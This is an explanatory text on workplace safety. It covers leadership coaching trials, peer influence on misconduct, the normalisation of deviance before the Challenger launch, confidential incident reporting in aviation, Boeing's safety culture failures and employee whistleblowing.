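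Results on building sites are more mixed. *Improving Construction Site Safety Through Safety Communication of Foremen*, published by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes a Danish trial by Kines and colleagues (2010) with seven foremen. Four had eight coaching sessions over 16 weeks, and the other three were controls. At the start, workers recalled safety coming up in only 6 to 16% of conversations. Safety talk rose clearly in one of the two coached groups, and the proportion of correct safety observations rose by 7% in one and 12% in the other. The researchers followed the groups for 16 weeks after the coaching, but this trial did not measure injuries either.

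A later Danish trial coached the safety coordinators at three building sites and compared those sites with three others. It found no significant change in talk about safety or in site safety. The researchers suggested that the coordinators, as members of the site's management team, saw their job mainly in terms of budget and schedule. Feedback on safety may have little effect on people who see their job this way.

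Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies of accident prevention in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*. They found that using feedback or leadership training to improve safety climate had modest effects over short periods. Engineering changes worked better, especially those that protect workers without their having to choose to use them. Enforcement worked more consistently than other approaches, but its effects were small. The review covers research only up to July 2015. In *The Role of Leadership and Governance in Occupational Safety and Health* (2026), RAND called for research on whether leadership training affects incident rates in the long term. None of the reviewed trials lasted long enough to settle this.

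Managers may need such feedback because they tend to see safety climate more favourably than their workers do, as managers did in a Tanzanian study, *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries* (2025). Workers also hear about safety from colleagues. In *Understanding the effects of supervisory and coworker safety communication* (2025), colleagues' safety talk was more than twice as strongly related to construction workers' behaviour as managers' was (0.545 against 0.234). These figures come from a statistical model rather than an experiment, and some colleagues may have been repeating what their manager had told them.

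### Favouritism, uneven enforcement and shared targets

Discretion lets a manager reward care that no formula can measure, but it also lets the manager excuse friends or anyone who produces a lot. In the earlier valve example, the technician did the second check once the manager caught one skipped check in ten. If the manager excuses the fastest technician three times out of four, that person's expected penalty falls from $40 to $10. The deterrents then total only $35, less than the $60 of bonus, so the fastest technician skips the check. Other technicians may start to skip it too once they see that the manager excuses fast workers.

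Financial advisers face this kind of unequal treatment. *When Harry Fired Sally* (Egan, Matvos and Seru) found that women were about 20% more likely than men to lose their jobs after misconduct. Differences in productivity or type of misconduct did not explain the gap, which was smaller at firms with a larger share of women among their managers and executives. In the Tanzanian steel study, workers' ratings of "management safety justice" (roughly, how fairly managers treat people over safety) and of the priority managers gave to safety both predicted injuries. But workers may also judge managers more harshly after being hurt.

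A firm can limit favouritism by taking some decisions away from managers, for example by requiring someone outside the production line to approve any exception to a gas test. But it can't do this for everything a manager praises or ignores during a shift. *It starts at the top*, an account of a review of leadership research by the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, concludes that senior leaders' commitments to safety improve results only when middle managers support them.

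Managers often have production targets of their own, and this is harder to fix with feedback. At Wells Fargo, district managers' incentive pay depended partly on sales, so giving them more discretion would probably not have reduced the pressure on bankers. Zohar and Luria point out that companies hold line managers directly accountable for speed and productivity but leave their responsibility for safety vague. For this reason, the trials at the refinery and the two food plants included the managers' superiors, who saw figures on safety and productivity together. The researchers used these figures to show them that more talk about safety had not reduced output.

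## Colleagues, conformity and gradual drift

A line manager may speak to a technician a few times a day, but the people at the next bench are there for the whole shift. They can influence the technician in at least three ways. Newcomers can learn from them what is possible, such as how to silence an alarm without finding out why it went off. They can also learn what is tolerated, by noticing that people who do this keep their jobs and their friends. And a technician who knows the alarm needs checking may say nothing for fear of standing out, especially where a shared bonus has turned the crew against reporting problems.

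These influences act on different terms of the decision rule for shortcuts. Learning a new trick raises the gain from a shortcut or lowers the chance of being caught. Seeing that nobody minds lowers the expected penalty and often the worker's own concern about harm, because a practice that experienced people follow every day looks safe. Fear of standing out belongs to the term for colleagues' disapproval. A firm can respond to the first two by closing loopholes and enforcing rules more visibly, but these measures do little for a worker who is afraid to be the only one objecting.

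### Asch's lines and the smoke-filled room

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had students say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other people in the room were working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. On those trials the students answered wrongly 36.8% of the time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Switzerland. When the group was wrong, students with no money at stake gave wrong answers 33% of the time. Almost none of them made a mistake when the group was right. Students who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer were wrong 25% of the time, so a small incentive weakened the group's influence but did not remove it.

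*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists retell their classic experiments, points out that about three-quarters of Asch's participants conformed at least once, but about two-thirds of the answers they gave under pressure were independent. Accounts of his work tend to stress how easily people give in. Conformity fell sharply when Asch let participants write their answers down instead of saying them aloud. Many of those who conformed evidently did not believe the wrong answer and were avoiding embarrassment.

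Franzen and Mader also asked their students five political questions. When the rest of the group wanted trade unions to have more power, 72% of the students agreed, compared with 29% when the group was against it. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. This gap is between students whom the group pushed in opposite directions, so it is not comparable with the 33% for lines. It still shows that groups influence matters of judgement, and deciding whether a pump sounds normal is more like giving an opinion than measuring a line.

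Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) studied a situation closer to a workplace hazard. Students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to come through a wall vent. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported it within six minutes. When two other people, both working for the researchers, glanced at the smoke and carried on writing, only one student in ten reported it. The researchers also tested eight groups of three real students, and someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student sitting alone, someone would have done so in 98% of groups.

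Most of the students who stayed in their seats said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for something harmless, such as steam. They had inferred this from other people's calm. In the groups of three, each student was probably watching the others for signs of alarm while trying to look calm. Control room staff could ignore a real warning in the same way, without anyone deciding to.

Later research supports this result but limits it. Fischer and colleagues (2011) pooled bystander studies with more than 7,000 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present, though the difference was smaller in clearly dangerous emergencies. Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched recordings of 219 street conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Other people's calm probably matters most when the signs of danger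 are ambiguous, as they often are early in a technical failure.

### Advisers who gained new colleagues in a merger

Influence among colleagues is hard to measure because people choose whom they work with, unlike the strangers briefly grouped together in a laboratory. After the American brokerage Stratton Oakmont was expelled from the industry, many of its advisers moved to other firms, where their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. The colleagues may have learned from the newcomers, but a firm willing to hire from Stratton Oakmont may already have been lax.

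Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, avoided this problem by studying mergers between financial advisory firms. Suppose firms A and B merge, and both have offices in Atlanta and Boston. B's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct, while everyone else has a clean record. After the merger, A's advisers in both cities have new colleagues, but only in Atlanta do those colleagues have a bad record. If misconduct then rises more among A's advisers in Atlanta than among those in Boston, a change in A's pay or rules can't explain the difference, because it would affect both offices.

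Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if a merger gave them colleagues with a history of it. An earlier draft of the study, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015), covers 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011 and reports that 1.8% of advisers committed fraud in the three years after a merger. At that rate, a 37% increase would mean about 25 offenders per 1,000 advisers instead of 18.

*How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018) estimates that each case of misconduct leads to an average of 0.59 more cases among colleagues. A firm that prevents 100 cases would therefore avoid about 159 in all. The study counts only customer complaints that ended in a settlement of at least $10,000 or a defeat in arbitration, which excludes most trivial grievances.

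The draft describes how the economists tested other explanations.

| Other explanation | How the study deals with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest people choose to work together | Uses colleagues who arrived through a merger, and their records from before it | Largely removed by the design |
| The firm's pay or rules encourage misconduct | Compares branches of the same firm | Removed by the design |
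| The new branch has a lax line manager | Leaves out everyone licensed to manage sales | Almost the same effect |
| The buyer's branch has weak controls | Compares the buyer's own advisers with those who joined them | No clear difference between the two groups |
| Some places have more fraud | Compares branches of the same firm in the same county | Effect remains |
| The pattern is a coincidence | Assigns advisers to random branches 5,000 times | No random result was even half as large |

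The design still depends on the assumption that firms do not choose merger partners because of the conduct of particular branches. The data also contain only misconduct that customers complained about. If an office with known offenders attracts more attention from customers and their lawyers, more of its advisers' offences will come to light even when their conduct has not changed.

The study also doesn't show whether advisers learned new ways to cheat or learned that their colleagues found cheating normal. The effect was somewhat stronger among advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, but that doesn't settle the question, because people probably pick up both methods and attitudes more readily from those they resemble. PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* describes a similar result from a study of police officers, whose records worsened after a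 colleague with misconduct allegations joined them.

Mergers themselves do not seem to increase misconduct. *Misconduct Synergies* reports that new cases among investment advisers fall after mergers, and that the merged firms part with many of the acquired employees who have bad records. This is compatible with what Dimmock and colleagues found, because they compared branches within merging firms and did not ask whether merging was good for the firm as a whole.

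### Inspectors who changed garages and staff who skipped hand-washing

Vehicle inspectors give a rough idea of how far one person adapts to a new workplace. In *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, Pierce and Snyder (2008) studied exhaust tests in a northern US state. Garages have a reason to pass polluting cars, because satisfied customers come back. The study followed 1,104 inspectors who worked at more than one garage. It measured each garage's leniency by the results of the other inspectors there, adjusted for the cars' age, model and mileage.

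When an inspector moved to a garage whose pass rate was ten percentage points higher, the inspector's own pass rate rose by about 1.8 points, so inspectors mostly kept to their own standards. The change appeared within the first month and did not grow noticeably after that. Pierce and Snyder take this as a sign that inspectors were adjusting to what their employer expected rather than changing their minds about right and wrong.

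The data don't show how much of this influence came from colleagues. A new garage may also have a different owner, pay and customers. On nearly half of the days in the sample, only one inspector was at work. Influence was more than three times as strong at large garages as at small ones, but large garages probably have more formal rules as well as more colleagues.

In *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene* (Lankford, Zembower and colleagues, 2003), observers followed staff into patients' rooms at a Chicago hospital and recorded 721 occasions on which they should have washed their hands. The table compares staff who were with other people to those who entered a room alone. Its last column applies the odds from this comparison to a hypothetical worker who washes 40% of the time when alone.

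| Who else was in the room | Odds of washing, compared with entering alone | Chance for the invented worker |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague of the same rank who washed | 1.1 | 42% |
| A more senior person who washed | 0.8 | 35% |
| Only people of lower rank | 0.6 | 29% |
| A colleague of the same rank who did not wash | 0.4 | 21% |
| A more senior person who did not wash | 0.2 | 12% |

The small differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The low figure when the senior did not wash is much less likely to be due to chance, but imitation may not explain all of it. The highest-ranking person in a group had no senior to copy, yet also tended to wash less than somebody alone. Groups may have been in more of a hurry, which would make both seniors and juniors less likely to wash.

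The same study shows that convenience can do little to increase handwashing. Partway through, the hospital moved to a new building with a staff sink in every patient's room, and handwashing fell from 53% of occasions to 23%. The sinks probably didn't cause the fall, since the new building was busier and had more unfamiliar staff, but they didn't prevent it.

### Whether good conduct spreads

In Lankford's hospital study, seeing someone else wash their hands did not make staff wash theirs more. In *The Unequal Diffusion of Honesty and Dishonesty in Workplace Networks*, Ferrali (2025) found the same imbalance at a large company, where dishonest behaviour spread between employees and honest behaviour did not. Dishonesty probably spread there because employees told each other about opportunities for collusion.

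If so, it makes sense that bad colleagues have more influence than good ones. A colleague who cheats may show others how to do it, while an honest one teaches them nothing new, since everyone already knows that honesty is possible. Learning what is tolerated and fear of standing out, by contrast, should spread good conduct as well as bad. Researchers may also miss some of the good influence because there is little room for it to show. In a branch where 98% of advisers would behave well anyway, a good example can improve only the other 2%.

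In *Hand hygiene behavior among Sri Lankan medical students during COVID-19 pandemic*, some of the 12 students interviewed said they had changed their behaviour to match fellow students' good practice. Stronger evidence of peer influence comes from supermarkets, where Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti (2009) found that cashiers worked faster when a fast colleague joined the shift, but only if that colleague could see them. The cashiers could not learn by watching someone behind them, so they probably sped up because they did not want to look slow.

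Asch's experiments also suggest that one good example can matter a lot. When one member of the group gave the correct answer, students made about a quarter as many mistakes as they did when the whole group gave the wrong answer. On a crew where nobody clips on their harness, the first person to clip on may therefore have more effect than the fifth, because the others no longer have to stand out alone.

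A colleague's misconduct can even discourage imitation. Olin Business School's *Workplace theft is contagious (and strategic)* (2019) describes a study of more than 83,000 servers at American chain restaurants. Theft spread among them, but when one colleague stole a lot, the others held back for fear that everyone would get caught.

Some honest employees leave a firm before they can set an example for their colleagues. In *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions*, Gelman and Shoham (2026) examined American financial advisers from 2004 to 2019. Among advisers with clean records, 17.8% left their firm in the year after misconduct there, compared with 15.3% when there had been none. Misconduct barely changed how often advisers with a record left. Honest advisers also tended to move to firms with less misconduct. They probably move to protect their reputations, since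 they were more likely to leave when the misconduct happened nearby or reached the news.

These departures concentrate offenders in the same firms even if colleagues don't influence each other, so a simple correlation between colleagues' records would exaggerate that influence. They also remove the people most likely to object, so a firm that tolerates a few offenders can lose much of its peer pressure for good conduct without changing its rules or bonuses.

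### How damaged seals became acceptable

Inspectors adapted to a new garage within weeks. Normalisation of deviance usually takes much longer, and people who stay at a workplace throughout may not notice it. The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

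The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint kept hot gas from escaping. The designers assumed that the gas would never damage the rings. NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after flights, so its engineers and those at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, could see that this assumption was wrong.

| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
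|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 1.3 mm into one ring | Blamed holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and tested better ways to apply it |
| February 1984 | Rings in two joints had eroded | Accepted this, because they calculated that erosion could not exceed 2.3 mm and a ring had sealed in a test with 2.4 mm missing |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed the first ring in two joints | Judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
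| April 1985 | Gas had burned 4.3 mm into the first ring of a nozzle joint and damaged the second | Placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight |

At first, any damage counted as a departure from the design. Then limited erosion became acceptable, and later so did gas getting past the first ring, as long as the second one held. Each decision came with an analysis and followed a flight that had returned safely. Each step looked small because people mostly compared the latest damage with earlier damage rather than with the original design.

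The space shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger's last launch were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, a run of 24 safe flights would still happen more than a third of the time. An experiment by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) suggests that people draw the wrong lesson from such runs. Participants who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk than those who did not, apparently because they saw a narrow escape as a success.

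Forecasters expected temperatures below freezing for Challenger's launch. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch until the rings reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint. NASA's managers replied that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, so the evidence did not show that cold was the cause. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

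Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then approved the launch over their engineers' objections. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke up.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the burden of proof had been reversed that night. Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but now it had to show that the launch was unsafe. The engineers couldn't show this with the charts they had prepared, which left out the flights without damage. Including those flights would have helped them. Of the 23 earlier flights with data, all four below 65°F had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones.

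### Drift within the rules or a knowing gamble

Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had begun her research expecting to find that they had broken them to keep to the schedule. The waivers that looked like evasions were an official procedure, with reviews and signatures. Engineers had reported the damage at formal meetings before launches and had repeatedly recommended flying. In her account, even the demand for proof on the last evening came from NASA's ordinary rule that numbers should support every technical recommendation, but the engineers' worry about cold rubber rested partly on judgement.

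This makes drift different from an ordinary shortcut. A welder who skips a gas test knows what the rule requires, and a line manager who catches the welder can insist on it. At NASA the accepted standard itself shifted through documented steps that people with the proper authority approved. Stricter enforcement would have done little to stop this, since it holds people to the current standard. Someone with the power to refuse approval would have had to compare each decision with the original design.

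Others believe that the managers knew they were accepting risk to keep to the schedule. The presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's management had reversed its advice at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. It was also considering a second supplier of boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the reliance on earlier successes to Russian roulette. He also rejected any safety margin for erosion, since the rings were not supposed to erode.

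The sociologist Charles Perrow, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, objected that Vaughan uses culture to explain events that power explains better, since the managers were able to overrule the engineers and did. Vaughan answers such criticism by arguing that NASA often postponed launches for technical reasons, and that a disaster would clearly harm the managers more than a delay. She accepts that there was schedule pressure, but thinks it had shaped what everyone, including the engineers, regarded as a reasonable risk, so nobody had to weigh lives against launch dates.

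The two readings fit different parts of the record. Drift better explains the years up to early 1985, when engineers and managers kept agreeing that the boosters were fit to fly. But that July, Boisjoly warned his superiors that the joint could cause a catastrophe, and in August Thiokol told NASA headquarters that the joint needed a better seal but that flights could continue in the meantime. By then, Thiokol had noticed the risk and was accepting it to keep the shuttle flying.

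The evening before the launch fits the rival explanation even better, because Thiokol's managers reversed a recommendation within about half an hour and without any new data. But the earlier drift may have made this easier. After years of accepting damaged rings, the engineers had no agreed limit to cite and could only argue that this launch would be worse than the others.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing. Foam had come off on most earlier flights, and the agency treated it as a maintenance problem. By then most of the managers were different from those in 1986, so the character of a few people is unlikely to explain both accidents. But the managers in 2003 were also working to a tight schedule, so the second accident doesn't show how much of the first was due to drift and how much to pressure.

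## Reporting hazards and speaking up

For a warning to prevent harm, someone has to notice a hazard, decide that a warning would be welcome, and report it. Then somebody with authority has to take the report seriously and change something. Thiokol's engineers noticed the damaged seals, reported them and argued against the launch, but Challenger flew anyway. Rules, rewards and norms can help or hinder each of these steps.

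| Step | Written rules | Rewards and penalties | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Define what counts as a fault | Output pay leaves less time to look | Colleagues' calm makes a fault look normal |
| Judge whether a warning is welcome | Promise protection | A bad review or dismissal may follow | Staff remember how the manager took the last warning |
| Report | Name a channel | An injury-rate bonus pays for silence | Crews dislike informers |
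| Be heard | Say who must investigate | The investigator may have a deadline too | A junior's word counts for less |
| Change something | Set a date for a reply | The repair comes out of somebody's budget | "It has always been like that" |

If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, only about a third of hazards lead to a change (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If fear cuts the second step's success rate to 20%, the share falls to 8%. Improving the other four steps to 90% would raise it only to 13%, so a firm gains most by finding its weakest step.

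The second step is a judgement much like the one behind a shortcut. A worker speaks up when

> (chance of a change × concern about the hazard) + any reward > (chance of retaliation × its cost) + colleagues' disapproval

In an invented example, a mechanic would pay $1,000 to see a faulty clamp replaced and thinks a report has a 50% chance of achieving that, so reporting is worth $500. Reporting also carries a 2% chance of losing the job, which would cost the mechanic $30,000, so the expected loss is $600. Annoyed colleagues add $100. The total cost of $700 exceeds the benefit, so the mechanic doesn't report the clamp. The mechanic would report it if a confidential channel halved the chance of retaliation, which would cut the cost to $400, or if the firm acted on 80% of reports, which would raise the benefit to $800.

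### Better-led wards that recorded more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected hospital wards with better leadership to have fewer drug errors, but found that they had more on record. She studied eight wards at two American teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the wards daily and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days. Wards whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher error rates (a correlation of 0.74).

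Edmondson's explanation is that a recorded error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to admit them. A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures, ranked the wards by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. Errors found only through voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with coaching. For errors that chart review also found, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Unpreventable drug reactions were unrelated to leadership, which is evidence against the idea that the better-led wards had sicker patients.

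With only eight wards, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. Edmondson also says she could not separate the errors people made from those they detected. Her data therefore show that a low error count is poor evidence of safety, but not that open wards are safer.

Reported errors can fall while safety gets worse. Suppose a ward makes 20 errors a month and staff report 80% of them, or 16. A harsher manager arrives, errors rise to 25, and staff now report 40%, or 10. Reports have fallen by more than a third, even though staff are making more errors. To find out what happened, the hospital needs a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as a regular review of charts.

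Edmondson later used the term psychological safety for the shared belief that people can admit mistakes without being punished. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she says it varies between wards of the same hospital and depends heavily on particular doctors and nurse managers. Those wards presumably had much the same written rules. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that members of psychologically safer teams asked for help and discussed errors more, and that their teams performed better. Frazier and colleagues (2017) pooled 136 samples and found that psychological safety was similarly linked to learning and sharing information. Most of this research relies on surveys taken at one time, so it can't rule out that good performance also makes a team feel safe.

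### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following spring, and hardly anyone used it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that pilots did not trust the agency, partly because they believed it had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for an earlier study of near misses. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the reports to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots.

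Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of an incident. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. For any other report, an analyst may phone the reporter for details, then returns the slip bearing the reporter's name and deletes anything else that might identify the people involved. One early report came from a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night, whom the controller had cleared down to 3,500 feet when the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800. It was the second such report, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures.

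Under the original scheme, the FAA also waived punishment for everyone involved in a reported incident, except in cases such as crimes, accidents and recklessness. After NASA took over in 1976, the number of reports rose about tenfold. This was probably less because of the immunity than because NASA received the reports instead of the FAA, and pilots' organisations now recommended the scheme to their members. The FAA had already offered to waive punishment in 1975, when few people reported anything. Supporters nevertheless credited the immunity, and an earlier scheme for near misses had collapsed after the FAA revoked its immunity. The number of reports also isn't a measure of how many accidents the system has prevented.

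### Immunity and accountability

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the immunity. He argued that it let people escape punishment for violations committed in full public view, and that a regulator has to be able to punish violations to deter them. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and lost another 116 because of the immunity. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation.

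Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, examined the lost cases. In about 28% of them, the FAA had failed to ask NASA within the 45-day limit whether a report existed. In another 40%, the FAA's own inspectors had described faults in the agency's equipment or procedures. Defenders of the system also pointed out that only about 3% of reports concerned violations.

The two sides compromised, and the resulting rules have changed little since. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional, the person reported it within ten days, and they had no other violation in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and incidents that reveal incompetence don't qualify. The protection now covers only the person who files the report. Reporting grew greatly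 in the following decades, so the wider immunity was evidently not essential.

These rules are close to what safety specialists call a just culture, in which an organisation doesn't punish honest errors that people report but still punishes recklessness. Its supporters have a good reply to Bond. Penalties deter people from choosing to break rules, but nobody chooses to misread an altimeter, so punishing a pilot who admits to it adds little deterrence, and the next pilot will keep quiet. The reply is weaker for carelessness, since fear of a penalty may make people pay more attention.

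It is also hard to say where honest error ends. The psychologist James Reason, who popularised the idea of a just culture, suggested asking whether a similarly qualified person might have done the same thing in the same circumstances. That test works for a mistake caused by a confusing switch, but when a whole crew has got used to skipping a check, everyone passes it. A promise of fairness also may not reassure staff if the decision rests with the manager whose schedule they delayed.

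There is some evidence from Denmark that a just culture increases reporting. In 2001 the country passed a law protecting aviation staff who report errors, and air traffic controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to roughly 900. No study of comparable quality shows how much a just culture reduces accidents.

### Teaching juniors to challenge captains

Confidential reports arrive days after an incident, but a co-pilot may have only seconds to speak up. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off in fog while a Pan Am jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, but did not press the point when the captain firmly said it was. The collision killed 583 people. The next year, a United flight engineer mentioned the fuel, but the captain was still dealing with a landing-gear problem when the plane ran out over Portland, Oregon.

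Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains captains to ask for views and juniors to raise concerns. Co-pilots learn to state the problem, then propose an action, then take control if the captain still doesn't respond. Crews rehearse this in simulators.

Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management training. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved better in simulators, but the researchers couldn't establish whether it reduced accidents, which were already too rare to compare. Aircraft, engines and air traffic control also improved over the same decades, which makes the training's effect harder to isolate. The training has not stopped crew members from keeping quiet about safety concerns. Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline, who reported staying silent about half the time when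 they had such a concern. Captains mostly wanted to preserve a good atmosphere, while junior crew members feared damaging relationships or being punished.

### Boeing

On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

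The FAA had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing's own staff, as it commonly does with large manufacturers. These employees, known as unit members, approve designs and witness tests for the FAA, but Boeing sets their pay. Zonebourse's *Boeing : huit ans après les crashs des 737 MAX* recounts that a US House committee criticised this arrangement in 2020 and concluded that Boeing's managers had put production ahead of safety. The committee had obtained a 2016 company survey in which 39% of responding unit members perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

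Congress ordered a review by outside experts, and the FAA published their findings in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Boeing's written safety procedures followed international and FAA standards, but the panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff on safety culture.

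Much of the trouble was at the second and third steps. Boeing managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also investigate safety reports from their own part of the company, and some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation. Staff were unsure which reporting system to use and doubted that the main one, Speak Up, was anonymous. They preferred to tell their manager, but the panel could not confirm that anyone recorded those warnings or followed them up systematically. Boeing did not consistently tell employees what had come of their reports. The panel saw the company pay attention to the speaking part of its motto, "Seek, Speak & Listen", but little or none to seeking and listening.

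Boeing had by then moved its unit members, more than 1,000 people, into an organisation separate from the design engineers. The panel thought this reduced the opportunities for retaliation but left some, especially through salaries and the ranking of staff for layoffs. Some unit members said their assignments were changed, without their asking, when they raised concerns. Because the panel relied mainly on interviews, its findings don't show how common this was.

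On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug (which fills an unused exit) blew out of a 737 MAX about six minutes after take-off from Portland. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains the cause in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had removed four bolts to open the plug and repair rivets, and somebody then closed it without putting the bolts back. Boeing's procedure called for a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection, but nobody created the record. None of the staff on duty when workers opened and closed the plug had experience of the job.

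The NTSB blamed the accident on inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and said that workers had struggled to comply with the procedure for at least ten years. The accident is therefore weak evidence that workers stayed silent out of fear. Several of those interviewed felt comfortable raising concerns with their managers, while others feared being seen as troublemakers. The NTSB planned a wider survey, but a seven-week strike intervened. The board concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture and recommended that an independent panel do so.

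The clearest failure was at the last step. Boeing's leaders already knew about the problems with training and with the removal procedure. The company had begun two safety reviews, one of training and Speak Up reports and one of the procedure, but had finished neither when the aircraft left the factory.

The FAA has since agreed with all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). It has also made safety management systems compulsory for manufacturers like Boeing. Boeing changed its bonuses and halted work for meetings where factory staff told managers more about poor training and the removal procedure. OPB (2025) reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy credited Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, with many improvements but wanted more. Two former Boeing managers told Zonebourse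 that the underlying problems remained.

In November 2026 Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, told a conference that difficult information usually emerges first on the factory floor, and that people keep reporting if they feel heard, respected and protected. Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026) also reports that the commercial aircraft division had announced a day earlier that it would cut 5% of its workforce. The expert panel had identified layoff rankings as a possible means of retaliation, so employees may judge the promise of protection partly by who loses their job.

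The FAA also has trouble with the later steps. In its 2023 staff survey, officials saw signs that safety employees felt free to speak up but were less satisfied with how leaders explained decisions, according to the National Academies. Some FAA accident investigators wanted new take-off procedures for the 737 MAX after an engine safety feature twice filled aircraft with smoke in 2023. The board with the final say declined, partly because the change might have overloaded pilots. A government watchdog later found that the board had not addressed all the investigators' concerns, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue*.

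### Going to the regulator

Employees who get no answer inside a firm can complain to a regulator. Such complaints prompt more than half of the inspections by OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, according to *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Many people never complain. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) lists the usual reasons: employees don't know about whistleblowing programmes, doubt that the regulator will investigate, or fear retaliation.

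Fear of losing income does seem to discourage reporting. Unemployment benefits make dismissal less costly. In the mechanic's case, benefits that cut the cost of losing the job from $30,000 to $15,000 would make reporting worthwhile. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in these benefits. Afterward, employees filed more safety complaints, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. Benefits don't change a firm's rules or bonuses, so this is unusually good evidence that the cost of retaliation keeps people quiet.

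*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* studies American counties as they joined a programme that passed arrested people's fingerprints to immigration authorities, which made complaining riskier. Safety complaints fell at workplaces with Hispanic workers, and injuries rose. The paper attributes the extra injuries to employers spending less on safety once workers were less likely to complain. If that is right, the possibility of a complaint protects even workers who never make one.

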